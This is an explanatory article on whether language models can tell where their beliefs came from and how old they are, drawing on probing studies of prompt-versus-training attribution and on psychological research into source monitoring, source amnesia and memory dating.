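# How language models track the provenance and recency of their own beliefs

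## What does it mean for a language model to know where a belief came from and how old it is?

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. A model's assertion can come from the text its developer trained it on, from text someone has just given it, or from its own earlier output. This origin is the assertion's provenance. Its recency can mean either how late in training the model learned it or how recently it was true in the world. Psychologists study how people trace memories to their origins, which they call source monitoring, and researchers now test whether models can do anything similar.

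Suppose a user asks a model who coaches a certain football club. The model may name someone who left two seasons ago, because that name appeared often in its training text. It may take the name from a club press release that the user pasted into the conversation. Or it may repeat a name it invented two turns earlier while writing a paragraph about the club. In each case the user gets a short answer, usually with no sign of where the name came from.

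### Weights, context and training

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns input into a prediction. They start as random values. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. These adjustments add up over trillions of tokens. If the same name follows "head coach" in thousands of match reports, that name becomes the likely continuation.

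Researchers call information stored this way parametric knowledge. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) point out in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that no single weight holds a fact and that recall depends on patterns spread across the network. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) attributes recall and error to the same process. A prompt about the signing of the Declaration of Independence may be enough for the model to produce "1776". When a prompt is not enough, the model still produces a fluent next word, which may be false.

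The press release reaches the model through the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and describes it as a "working memory" separate from the training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the company's current models. Information in the window is contextual knowledge, and reading it does not change the weights. Each reply also joins the window and becomes input for the next one. The invented coach comes back because, by the third turn, the made-up name is in the same window as the press release. Chat software marks who wrote each turn, but not which of the model's own statements had any basis.

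A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model, and it does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may add three more, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of good replies and on people's judgements of which reply is better. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, observe that these judgements reward fluent, confident and agreeable answers, but that the training doesn't directly supervise the computation that produces them. This matters a good deal for research on memory, and some experimenters use only base models because they worry that chat training will distort what they want to measure.

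### Why a fact arrives without a source or a date

Next-token training does not require a model to track the sources of its training text. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) describes that text as usually unordered and undifferentiated, without metadata, so a model has to tell an encyclopedia from a rumour mainly by style. Developers do not normally attach dates either, though an article may mention its own date, and the model learns from that as it does from any other words. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on both "Lebron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "Lebron James plays for the Lakers". Without dates, the two sentences conflict, and the model can end up with low confidence in either team.

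Developers do this out of habit and could change it. Dhingra's group put a string such as "year: 2018" in front of each training text. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did the same with each article's web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country. Both the labelled and the unlabelled model received the country at test time. Labelling produced a small but real gain at three billion weights. The labelled model shifted its preference in the right direction for both countries in 24.1% of question pairs, compared with 21.4% for the unlabelled model.

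The one date that developers publish is the training cutoff, when the training data stops. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts it at August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, though both are January 2026 for this model. Finding out how far a model's knowledge actually extends takes experiments. According to the same page, Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and promises at least a year of service. By the earliest date Anthropic might retire it, its newest training data will be more than sixteen months old, and a club could have changed coaches twice in that time.

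### Four questions that come apart

"Does the model know how old this is?" runs several questions together.

- Which source did the answer come from: training, the prompt, or the model's own earlier words?
- When, in the course of training, did the model learn it?
- What is the date now?
- Does the fact still hold?

Answering one of these questions correctly doesn't answer the others. For example, when a model learned a fact doesn't determine how old the fact is or how long it will stay true. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six successive batches of facts about famous people, with made-up names in place of the real ones. One of their sample facts is a birth in the 1st century BC. A model that first saw this fact in the sixth batch would have learned it in the final stage of training, even though the event is two thousand years old.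 A model could also learn the capital of Alaska at the very start of training and still be right decades later. In ordinary training, developers shuffle the text, so the order in which a model learns about events is little guide to the order in which they happened.

Knowing the current date is a separate problem, because a model's weights contain no clock. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers the year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. For RedPajama-7B, whose training data ends in June 2023, that year was 2021. The year a model treats as the present can therefore lag behind its training cutoff even before deployment, and the gap from the real date grows afterward.

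Whether the fact still holds depends partly on all this and partly on how quickly facts of that kind change. Dhingra et al. contrasted the capital of Alaska, which is unlikely to change in twenty years, with its governor, whom nobody can predict that far ahead. Football coaches are even harder to predict than governors. A press release in the prompt doesn't settle the question by itself, because it may date from 2019. A model could have the source, the time of learning and today's date all correct and still name the wrong coach if the club dismissed him this morning.

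### Encoded, used, reported

Three kinds of evidence could show that a model keeps track of where the coach's name came from. The information is encoded if a researcher can read it from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. It is used if it affects the model's answer. It is reported if the model can state it when asked.

The usual instrument for the first is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability:

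p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the values the probe has learned, and p might be the probability that the coach's name came from training. With two activations (real models have thousands), h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 give a total of 1.5 and p = 0.82. The researchers then test the probe on new cases. If it gets 90 of 100 right where guessing would get 50, the activations carry information about the source. Researchers mostly keep probes simple because a complex one may learn to compute something that the network never uses, a problem discussed in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

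Accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates yes from no, so many studies report the AUROC instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three answers from training (the positive cases) score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three from the prompt score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the training answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 0.1 would still label all six answers "from training", giving an accuracy of 50%.

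Villuri's team found something very close to this when they asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Much of this information was also present in the model's output scores. The gap between its scores for YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.89, but YES always scored higher. Moving the decision threshold raised accuracy to 81%. The team adds a caution that applies to much probing work. When a model writes its answer freely, a classifier that sees only ten surface features of the text can do as well as a probe, in which case the probe has revealed nothing hidden.

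Information can also sit in a network to no purpose. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, mentions "leftover" information from earlier steps that nothing downstream picks up. A successful probe is therefore a necessary condition for use and no more than that, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) puts it. (A failed one is weaker evidence than it looks, since the probe may simply have been too crude.)

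Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, measured the gap between what a model encodes and what it answers, using sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where the person leaving is John although Mary is the nearer noun. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B picked the right person 25% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the best probe got 90%. With only 24 sentences of this type and a probe chosen as the best of many, the 90% is surely too high, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

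Coaches supply a case of their own. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, head coaches among them, and looked for cases where a base model preferred the old name to a plain question and the new name once the question carried a date. In symbols, with q the question and c the date:

P(old | q) > P(new | q), but P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

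Such conflicts made up 4% to 10% of the changes for which the model could produce the newer name. Adding "As of" and a date recovered that name in 61–81% of these conflicts, so in those cases the model had stored the name but did not use it by default. To show what drives the answer, the team copied activations from the run with the date into the run without it. At each network's most sensitive layer, this flipped the answer in 72–85% of cases. Showing that a model uses information generally requires an intervention like this, because a correlation between activations and answers does not show which activations affect the answer.

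Models often fail to report information that they hold internally. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared a probe with the model's stated answers on which capabilities a query called for. Only the probe was fully correct on 29.6% of 920 queries, and only the stated answer was on 3.6%. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asked models whether they felt they knew a word before they tried to produce it. Both a probe and the probability a model placed on "Yes" predicted failure better than chance, but the model's verbal rating did not reliably do so. In Krasheninnikov's model, a probe could distinguish names learned in the first batch from names learned in the last with about 90% accuracy. After extra training on the task, the model could state which batch a name came from with about 80% accuracy.

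A model's ability to report facts about a source does not guarantee that it will use them, as Ahdritz and Kleiman's results show. Every model they tested could say which of several sources was more trustworthy. Yet when the only relevant document was a piece of fan fiction, and the instructions said to disregard unreliable sources, GPT-4o repeated the document's figure in 99.8% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of these 2025 models at the task, did so in 71.3%. A model can also report correctly without tracking anything. If 95 of 100 coach questions arrive with no document attached, a model that always says "from my training data" will be right 95 times.

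When a model reports its confidence in an answer, researchers check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that names 100 coaches at 80% confidence is well calibrated if 80 of the names are correct, and overconfident by 25 percentage points if only 55 are. AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reported 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence would be the same whether it was right or wrong. For facts that can change, confidence should also fall as the training data ages, quickly for coaches and hardly at all for capitals.

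### What "belief" means for a model

Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the simplest argument that they do: models evidently know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. It also raises the main difficulty, which is that beliefs are supposed to track the truth, whereas a model might predict text without representing the world at all. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) replies that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal, including predicting text.

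Experiments on provenance need only a minimal definition of belief, as a proposition that a model asserts or relies on consistently. This definition doesn't require consciousness. Whether models are consistent enough to have beliefs in this sense can be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. The requests about a patient, for instance, included whether the patient has kidney disease, whether to order a test, and whether to take a bet on the result. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the responses and tried to predict the others from it. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time, on a scale that generalises the AUROC. Weaker models did much worse. If a model names a different coach each time someone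 rewords the question, it has no belief about the coach in this sense, so there is little point in asking about the belief's provenance.

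## How do people judge where and when they learned something?

Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could not say where they learned it. If pressed, they would probably guess school. But they can usually say who told them this morning's office gossip. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) describes a framework that covers all these cases, and psychologists still use it.

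### Memories carry no source label

According to the framework, people work out where a memory came from by what it contains, because it does not come with a label for its origin. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the contents that matter: the place and time of the event, sensory detail such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental work of reasoning or imagining. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

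These cues make a source more likely but don't prove it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a person's memories of things seen include a colour, as do 30% of their memories of things imagined. If the two kinds are equally common, 80 out of every 110 memories with a colour, or 73%, come from seeing. A person who concluded "I saw it" whenever a memory included a colour would be wrong 27% of the time, even with sound reasoning. More cues improve the odds, but the two kinds of memory still overlap. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, point out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. They hold that the same mechanisms produce right and wrong attributions. Errors are more common when the sources are similar, when the person was distracted during the event, and when they have little time to decide.

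People usually judge a memory's source quickly. When a mistake would have serious consequences, they take longer and consider what else they know. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town at the time.

People also judge where they learned something by which source seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who remembers a left-wing opinion and may decide that it came from a left-wing newspaper. This inference fails when a paper runs a column from the other side. Because the reader can make it without any memory of reading the opinion, a correct answer about a source is weak evidence that the person remembers it. Researchers therefore use mathematical models to separate remembering from informed guessing.

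People pay attention to sources when they form a belief, since they more readily accept what a reliable person tells them. But they seem to store most beliefs without recording the source and to work it out later, according to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*. A patient may accept advice because a doctor gave it, and years later still believe it without remembering the doctor. Sometimes it isn't clear which source is the right one. Someone who expects rain after watching a weather report could name the map, the presenter or their own inference as the source.

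### Did it happen, or did I imagine it?

One part of this account, reality monitoring, is older than the framework. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term in 1981 for how people separate memories of things they perceived from memories of things they thought or imagined. For example, someone might try to remember whether they took a pill or only meant to.

Garrison's group studied this with 45 adults and a large set of familiar word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy". In some trials participants saw or heard both words, while in others they got only "Laurel and …" and had to supply the second word themselves. They then said the complete pair aloud or in their heads. After each block of 24 pairs, participants took a test. They saw or heard the first words again, mixed with first words from 12 new pairs, and decided for each one whether they had perceived the second word, had imagined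 it, or had not met the pair before.

After a correction for false alarms, participants recognised 89.8% of the pairs they had completed themselves and 82.8% of the pairs they had perceived whole. But they made more mistakes about the source of the self-completed pairs when the words came through headphones than when they appeared on a screen. The framework predicts this, because silent speech is more like a heard voice than like print. An earlier experiment by Johnson and two colleagues gives more direct evidence. People who imagined words in another speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had heard those words than people who imagined them in their own voice.

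When participants in Garrison's experiment misjudged an imagined word, they also tended to call it perceived rather than new. They were less inclined to call a misjudged perceived word imagined. Many experiments have found this externalisation bias. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of thinking of something, so when they don't, they credit an outside source. However, some of the asymmetry in Garrison's experiment may come from the scoring. The measure is a share of all errors, and participants failed to recognise perceived words more often, which by itself leaves a smaller share for "imagined".

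A similar experiment suggests that the bias depends on the question. *Reality Monitoring and Metamemory in Adults with Autism Spectrum Conditions* (Cooper, Plaisted-Grant and colleagues, 2016) compared 24 autistic adults with 24 others. Among the words they recognised, the comparison group correctly identified 82% of the perceived ones and 84% of the imagined ones, where guessing would give 50%, so they showed no clear bias. But when asked who had read each word pair aloud, the same people correctly attributed 95% of the experimenter's pairs and 84% of their own. They attributed their own pairs to the experimenter about three times as often as they attributed the experimenter's to themselves.

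The autistic participants recognised as many words as the other participants but were less accurate about the words' sources, so remembering an item and remembering its source seem to be partly separate abilities. Response timing also suggests this, because people who must answer at a signal can recognise an item sooner than they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that imagination is hard to tell from perception because the brain uses the same perceptual systems for both. To imagine whether a couch will fit through a door, a person needs to know how objects look as they turn, which the visual system has already learned from experience. A separate system for imagination would have to duplicate all of that knowledge. But because the system is shared, its activity may reflect either the world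 or a thought.

Vividness helps people tell imagined scenes from real ones, since imagined scenes are usually fainter, but people are more likely to mistake a vivid mental image for a real object. A sense of deliberate control also helps, but some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also direct their attention when they look at real things. Dijkstra and her co-authors conclude that neither cue is enough on its own and that the brain must weigh them together. How it does so is still unknown.

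### Source amnesia, cryptomnesia and false fame

In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but forgets the episode in which they learned it. Evans and Thorn named the condition in the 1960s after observing it in people who had been hypnotized. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan studied it in patients with memory disorders in *Retrieval without Recollection* (1984). One of two experimenters told each patient invented facts about well-known and unknown people, and the patients later had to recall the facts and which experimenter had told them each one. Their memory for the source was selectively impaired.

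Healthy older people have a milder form of the problem. In *Source Memory*, Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994) recorded 32 people, each stating one invented fact about a celebrity, such as that John Wayne had been a minister before he became an actor. Participants saw a photograph of each speaker while they listened. Half of the participants rated how likable the speaker looked, and half rated how believable the fact was. Ten minutes later, they answered questions about the facts and described each speaker's sex, race and age, and whether the speaker wore a hat or glasses. Someone guessing would get all five details right once in 32 tries.

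In the believability group, young adults recalled 93% of the facts and older adults 90%, yet the older adults remembered less about who had said them. Scores this high might hide a difference in memory for the facts themselves, so the researchers had another group of older adults in the likability condition hear the facts an extra time. This raised their recall of facts to about the same level as young adults' (64% against 62%). Older adults remembered sources less well with both rating tasks, so simply ignoring the speakers is unlikely to be the cause.

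Cryptomnesia is unintentional plagiarism, in which someone remembers an idea but takes it for a new one, or takes another person's idea for their own. Brown and Murphy produced it in the laboratory in 1989. The Marginalian (2014) quotes a summary of their experiment by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and afterwards to think of ones nobody had mentioned. When recalling their own, 75% of the students included at least one of someone else's examples, and 70% repeated an earlier example when asked for new ones. These percentages count every student who made at least one such mistake, so they don't measure how often individual answers were copied.

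The rate of inadvertent plagiarism depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a computer "partner" at finding words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. Participants in *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism*, by contrast, read and produced real examples of some categories and made-up examples of others, then had to come up with something truly original. They repeated real examples more often than chance would predict, but not made-up ones, although a separate perceptual test showed that they had kept some memory of the made-up ones. Perhaps people rarely plagiarise by accident when they are seriously trying to be original. People also make the opposite error, often including their own ideas when they try to recall a partner's.

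A third error is to misjudge why something feels familiar. In 1989 Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names of people who weren't famous. The participants later saw those names mixed with new ones, some of them famous, and judged which were famous. Soon after reading the list, they could remember it and rule out its names. A day later, they were more likely to call a non-famous name famous if it had been on the list. The names still felt familiar, but the participants had forgotten why, and fame was a reasonable explanation.

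### Judging one's own memory

Jacoby's participants were relying on a judgement about their own memory. Psychologists call such knowledge and judgements metamemory. A familiar example is when someone can't recall a name but feels sure they know it.

Until the 1960s, nobody had measured whether such feelings were accurate. They seemed impossible to check because the person could not produce the answer. In 1965, J. T. Hart checked them by testing recognition instead. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and, for each one they failed, judged whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. They picked the right answer more often when they had felt that they knew it, so the feeling carried information about what was in memory.

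Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave the field its usual vocabulary in 1990. They distinguished learning and remembering from a higher level that oversees them. Through monitoring, the higher level receives information about the lower one, as when a student judges that they have learned a chapter, and through control it directs the lower one, as when the student closes the book. Bad monitoring therefore harms learning, because a student who wrongly believes they have learned the chapter will stop studying too early, however well they could have learned it.

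Asher Koriat argued in 1993 that people's feeling of knowing an answer they can't recall depends on how much comes to mind when they search for it, and that they have no direct access to the answer itself. In one of his experiments, people memorised short strings of letters, later wrote down whatever letters they could, and rated how likely they were to recognise the full string. The ratings rose with the number of letters they produced, whether or not those letters were correct. The feeling is usually a good guide because most of what comes to mind is correct, but it misleads when a question brings up a lot of wrong material. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, many people think at once of Sydney, its harbour and its opera house, and a stronger feeling of knowing makes them more confident in the wrong city.

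To measure how well such judgements track the truth, researchers often use the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, and D is the number in which the wrong answer did. Suppose someone fails to recall the answers to six questions and rates their chance of recognising each on a scale from 0 to 100. On the multiple-choice test they get the questions rated 80, 60 and 30 right and those rated 70, 30 and 10 wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in six of them and the lower rating in two (60 against 70, and 30 against 70). Gamma leaves out the remaining pair, which is tied at 30. So γ = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

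Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that confidence has no relation to being right. When there are no ties, it equals twice the AUROC minus one. Like the AUROC, it doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so adding 10 points to all six ratings would not change it. Because gamma leaves out ties, it can also overstate how well confidence tracks being right for people who use only a few different ratings. If the same person had rated one question 90 and the other five 50, and had got the question rated 90 right, gamma would be a perfect 1.0.

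People can also judge their source memory in this way. Cooper's participants rated their confidence by moving a bar from low to high. Confidence rose with accuracy about the source in both the autistic group and the comparison group, as measured by an ordinary correlation instead of gamma. It tracked accuracy less closely in the autistic group when participants judged whether they had seen or imagined a word, but not when they judged who had spoken.

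### Dating a memory

People mostly reconstruct when something must have happened, rather than recalling a stored date. William Friedman reviewed the research in 1993 and found no single code for time in memory. In *Time in autobiographical memory* (2004), he again rejected both a uniform time tag and a memory store arranged chronologically.

Friedman's review distinguished three kinds of information that people might use to judge when something happened. Distance is a sense of how long ago an event was, which people may get from a general quality of the memory, such as its strength or vividness. Location is the event's place in a known pattern, such as the time of day, the season or one's years at college. Someone who remembers wearing a heavy coat at a wedding can infer that it was in winter without any sense of how long ago it was. Relative order is knowledge that one event came before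 another. On one theory, people store this order only if the later event reminds them of the earlier one as it happens.

*Development of temporal reconstructive abilities* reports that the review found much more support for location than for distance. In one of Friedman's own studies, for example, he asked people who had felt an earthquake in Ohio nine months earlier when it had happened. They were more accurate about the hour of the day than about the month. A sense of elapsed time could not produce that pattern, because anyone who could count back nine months to the nearest hour would also know the month. But people who remembered being at work or eating lunch could easily work out the hour.

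Later research found a modest role for distance. To isolate it, Friedman and Huttenlocher (1997), in *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events*, chose stories from *60 Minutes*, an American television programme, that viewers could not easily date by connecting them with other events at the time. Participants estimated when each story had aired and judged which of two stories was more recent. They could tell the times of stories apart within the past month or two, but mostly could not do so for older stories. Estimates for ordinary news events, which people can connect to other memories, were accurate over the whole range.

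Children seem to have a similar sense of distance, although its range may be longer. In *The effects of elapsed time and retrieval on young children's judgments*, events felt more distant to children the longer ago they happened, up to about five months. Reminding some of the children of an event shortly before asking about it made no difference to how recent it seemed. If children judged recency simply by the strength of a memory, the reminder should have made the event seem more recent. It remains unclear what the sense of distance depends on.

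For older events, adults often start from a landmark, such as the beginning of a language course, and narrow the date down from there. Sometimes they simply know the date, and then they are usually right. Neusar and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of the dates people said they knew were accurate.

Tim Curran and Friedman looked for signs of the two processes in the brain. They showed students three lists of line drawings over two days. Students saw the first two lists a day apart in the same setting. They saw the third right after the second, but in a different room, with a different background colour, chair and rating task. In one test, students judged whether each picture was from the first day or the second, and the instructions encouraged them to go by intuitive feel. In the other, they judged which of the second day's two lists each picture came from, with encouragement to remember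 the setting.

The analysis compared responses to pictures from the middle list, which appeared in both tests, so the memories were equally old. Students took an average of 1.84 seconds to respond correctly to old pictures when they had to recall the setting and 1.26 seconds when they went by feel. Electrodes over the front of the head also recorded a response to old pictures that was 1.10 microvolts larger than the response to new ones in the setting test, but only 0.30 microvolts larger in the other test, between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds after a picture appeared.

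Both results fit the idea that reconstructing a time is slower than sensing a distance and uses the frontal brain more. But the instructions told students which strategy to try, so the experiment does not show which one people choose on their own. Only 22 of the 40 students provided usable recordings. New pictures, which students had no memory of, also produced a slightly larger response in the setting test, so some of the extra activity may reflect the effort of searching memory rather than evaluating what the search found.

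## Can a model tell what it read in the prompt from what it learned in training?

When someone pastes a club's press release into a chat and asks who coaches the club, the model may take the name from the press release or from its training. Researchers usually test this with a prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training. If a prompt states that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan and then asks for his citizenship, the answer "Japan" almost certainly comes from the prompt, and "the USA" from training.

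### When the prompt contradicts training

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) built thousands of such prompts for four models with roughly one to eight billion weights. They first had each model complete short statements about people, places and companies, and treated its answers as its parametric knowledge, even when they were wrong. They then put a false version of each statement before the original, using replacements to which the model gave a very low probability. An answer that matched the false version counted as coming from the prompt, and one that matched the model's earlier answer as coming from memory. The team excluded answers that matched neither. For example, Llama3-8B first gave Lisa Appignanesi's citizenship as the UK, but answered France when the prompt gave it as Finland.

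The models mostly followed the prompt. To test whether activations predicted which source a model would follow, the team grouped the facts by type, such as geography, media or religion, then trained each probe on all the groups but one and tested it on the remaining one. The best probe was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used activations from the 15th layer of a small model, Pythia-1.4B, at the words that name the relation (for example, "is headquartered in"). Probes on the first word of the prompt did no better than chance, as expected, because that word comes before the false claim. The 87% is probably somewhat high, because it is the best result from many layers, positions and models. Scores also varied with the random choice of examples, in some cases with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

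Brink and colleagues object that conflict prompts give the model two answers to choose between, so a probe may detect how the model makes that choice instead of where the answer came from. The 2024 results suggest one way this could happen. When models answered from memory, the subject tended to appear more often in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising famous subjects.

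Prompts that conflict with what the model knows are also a special case, since many everyday documents agree with that knowledge or have nothing to do with it. Tighidet's group acknowledged that they had not tested prompts of those two kinds.

### Giving the model only one source

Brink's group designed prompts in which the answer could come only from the passage or only from the model's memory. They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked out names of people, places and other things in each passage. For every name, they ran three tests of whether the model could produce it without seeing the passage. If the model passed any of them, they treated the name as known and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove every mention of it from the passage, so that only memory could supply it. If the model failed all three, they left the name in and removed a different one, so that both kinds of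 passage were edited similarly. Each prompt ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called …", which the model had to complete.

This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion weights. The main probe took a weighted average of the activations in all layers and applied a linear classifier to it. The team scored the probe with F1, which combines the share of a class's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Averaged over both classes, F1 was close to accuracy here. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the model's answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name.

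Some of the probe's success could come from the wording of the passages. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. Passages with unknown names contained more phrases like "born in", while those with known names used broader vocabulary such as "countries". But the probe scored much higher than these classifiers, which indicates that the activations add a good deal of information. The probe also did better than the 2024 method on conflict prompts, which that method was trained on. It scored 0.77 to 0.81 without training on such prompts, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the 2024 method.

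Even so, a simpler account of the result remains. In the training examples, the answer always appears in the prompt when the prompt is the source and never appears when memory is the source. A probe could learn to detect that the model is repeating a name it has just seen, whether or not it got the name from there. The team ran three checks that bear on this:

- They paired questions the model could already answer with random passages. The probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't simply respond to the presence of a passage.
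- They used unrelated passages that happened to contain the right answer word for word. The probe's score fell to 0.72, and that of a more complex probe fell to 0.54, close to guessing.
- They gave the model relevant passages for questions it could also answer from memory. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the prompt.

The second result suggests that part of the signal comes from the answer being visible in the prompt, though perhaps the model took some answers from the unrelated passages. The third shows that the probe detects more than whether the model knows a fact. Brink's group also take it as evidence that models default to the prompt when both sources are available. But no one knows the correct label for those answers, and a probe that only detected repeated names would give much the same result.

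The probe's classifications have some practical value because they correlate with errors. When a question had to be answered from memory and the passage was irrelevant, answers classified as coming from the prompt were wrong up to 70% more often than the others. When the answer was in the passage but not in the model's memory, answers classified as coming from memory were wrong about 30% more often. A relevant but outdated document can cause similar errors, which is a problem for deployed systems.

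### When the prompt and memory agree

Suppose the press release names a coach the model already knew about from training. The model would give the same answer using either source, so we can't tell from the answer which one it used.

An earlier study shows the difficulty. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave nine models between 2 and 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to use the information to describe the topic. They split each reply into single facts and checked whether the supplied sentences supported each one. Given four sentences about the Boeing 717, GPT-4o repeated that the aircraft was a twinjet and added that it could carry up to 117 passengers. The first fact counted as contextual and the second as parametric. With longer prompts, about 70% of the facts in a typical reply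 were contextual and 30% parametric. (Phi-3, a small model, was an exception, at about half and half.)

These percentages describe where the facts could have come from. A model trained on a lot of text about aircraft could say that the 717 is a twinjet without the supplied sentences. Tao's team confirmed, for a sample of topics, that a model's description written without those sentences closely resembled the article. Their 70% therefore includes facts that a model may have recalled from training, even though they were also in the prompt.

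Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, look for the difference inside the model. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), borrows its name and general idea from the way people separate what they perceived from what they imagined. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a passage and ask it to continue a piece of it. Record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, meaning the list of activations that one layer passes to the next. Call this h_c.
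2. Make the same request without the passage and record the hidden state again. Call this h_0.
3. Subtract the second from the first. The difference shows how the passage changed the model's internal state.
4. Reduce the difference to one number by projecting it onto a direction v:

s = (h_c − h_0) · v

For example, suppose the model's state consists of only two activations. If h_0 = (1, 2), h_c = (4, 3) and v = (0.8, 0.6), then h_c − h_0 = (3, 1) and s = 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0. A passage that moved the state at right angles to v would score zero, however large the movement.

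The direction v is the one along which the differences vary most, estimated separately for each layer from 100 passages. Finding it doesn't require knowing which passages the model saw in training. The method repeats the calculation in 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, and a simple classifier learns to combine the results. The classifier also receives two measures of how much the passage changed the model's output, but leaving these out made almost no difference.

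Yu's team used 250 Wikipedia passages per model and assumed that half were in the model's training data ("members") and half were not ("non-members"). Across nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, CRM distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the likelihood of the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one of these likelihood methods, which averages the log probabilities of the text's least likely tokens, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens.

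CRM has a smaller advantage over a stronger baseline. The team trained an ordinary classifier on the model's final hidden state for the passage alone, without comparing two runs, and its AUROC averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for CRM. The classifier did better than CRM on both Llama models. The exact figures are uncertain, since the paper gives scores of both 0.778 and 0.957 for Llama-3.1-8B on these Wikipedia passages. A version of CRM that used the membership labels to choose v reached 0.97 to 0.98 on three models, but these scores may be inflated because the 100 passages used to choose v were also among the 250 test passages.

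Yu's team say that CRM detects whether a model has seen a document before, but not which source produced a particular answer. A model may have seen a passage in training and still rely on the copy in the prompt. It may also recall a fact it learned elsewhere while processing a passage it has never seen. In the coach example, CRM might suggest that the press release was in the training data, but the user still wouldn't know where the name in the answer came from.

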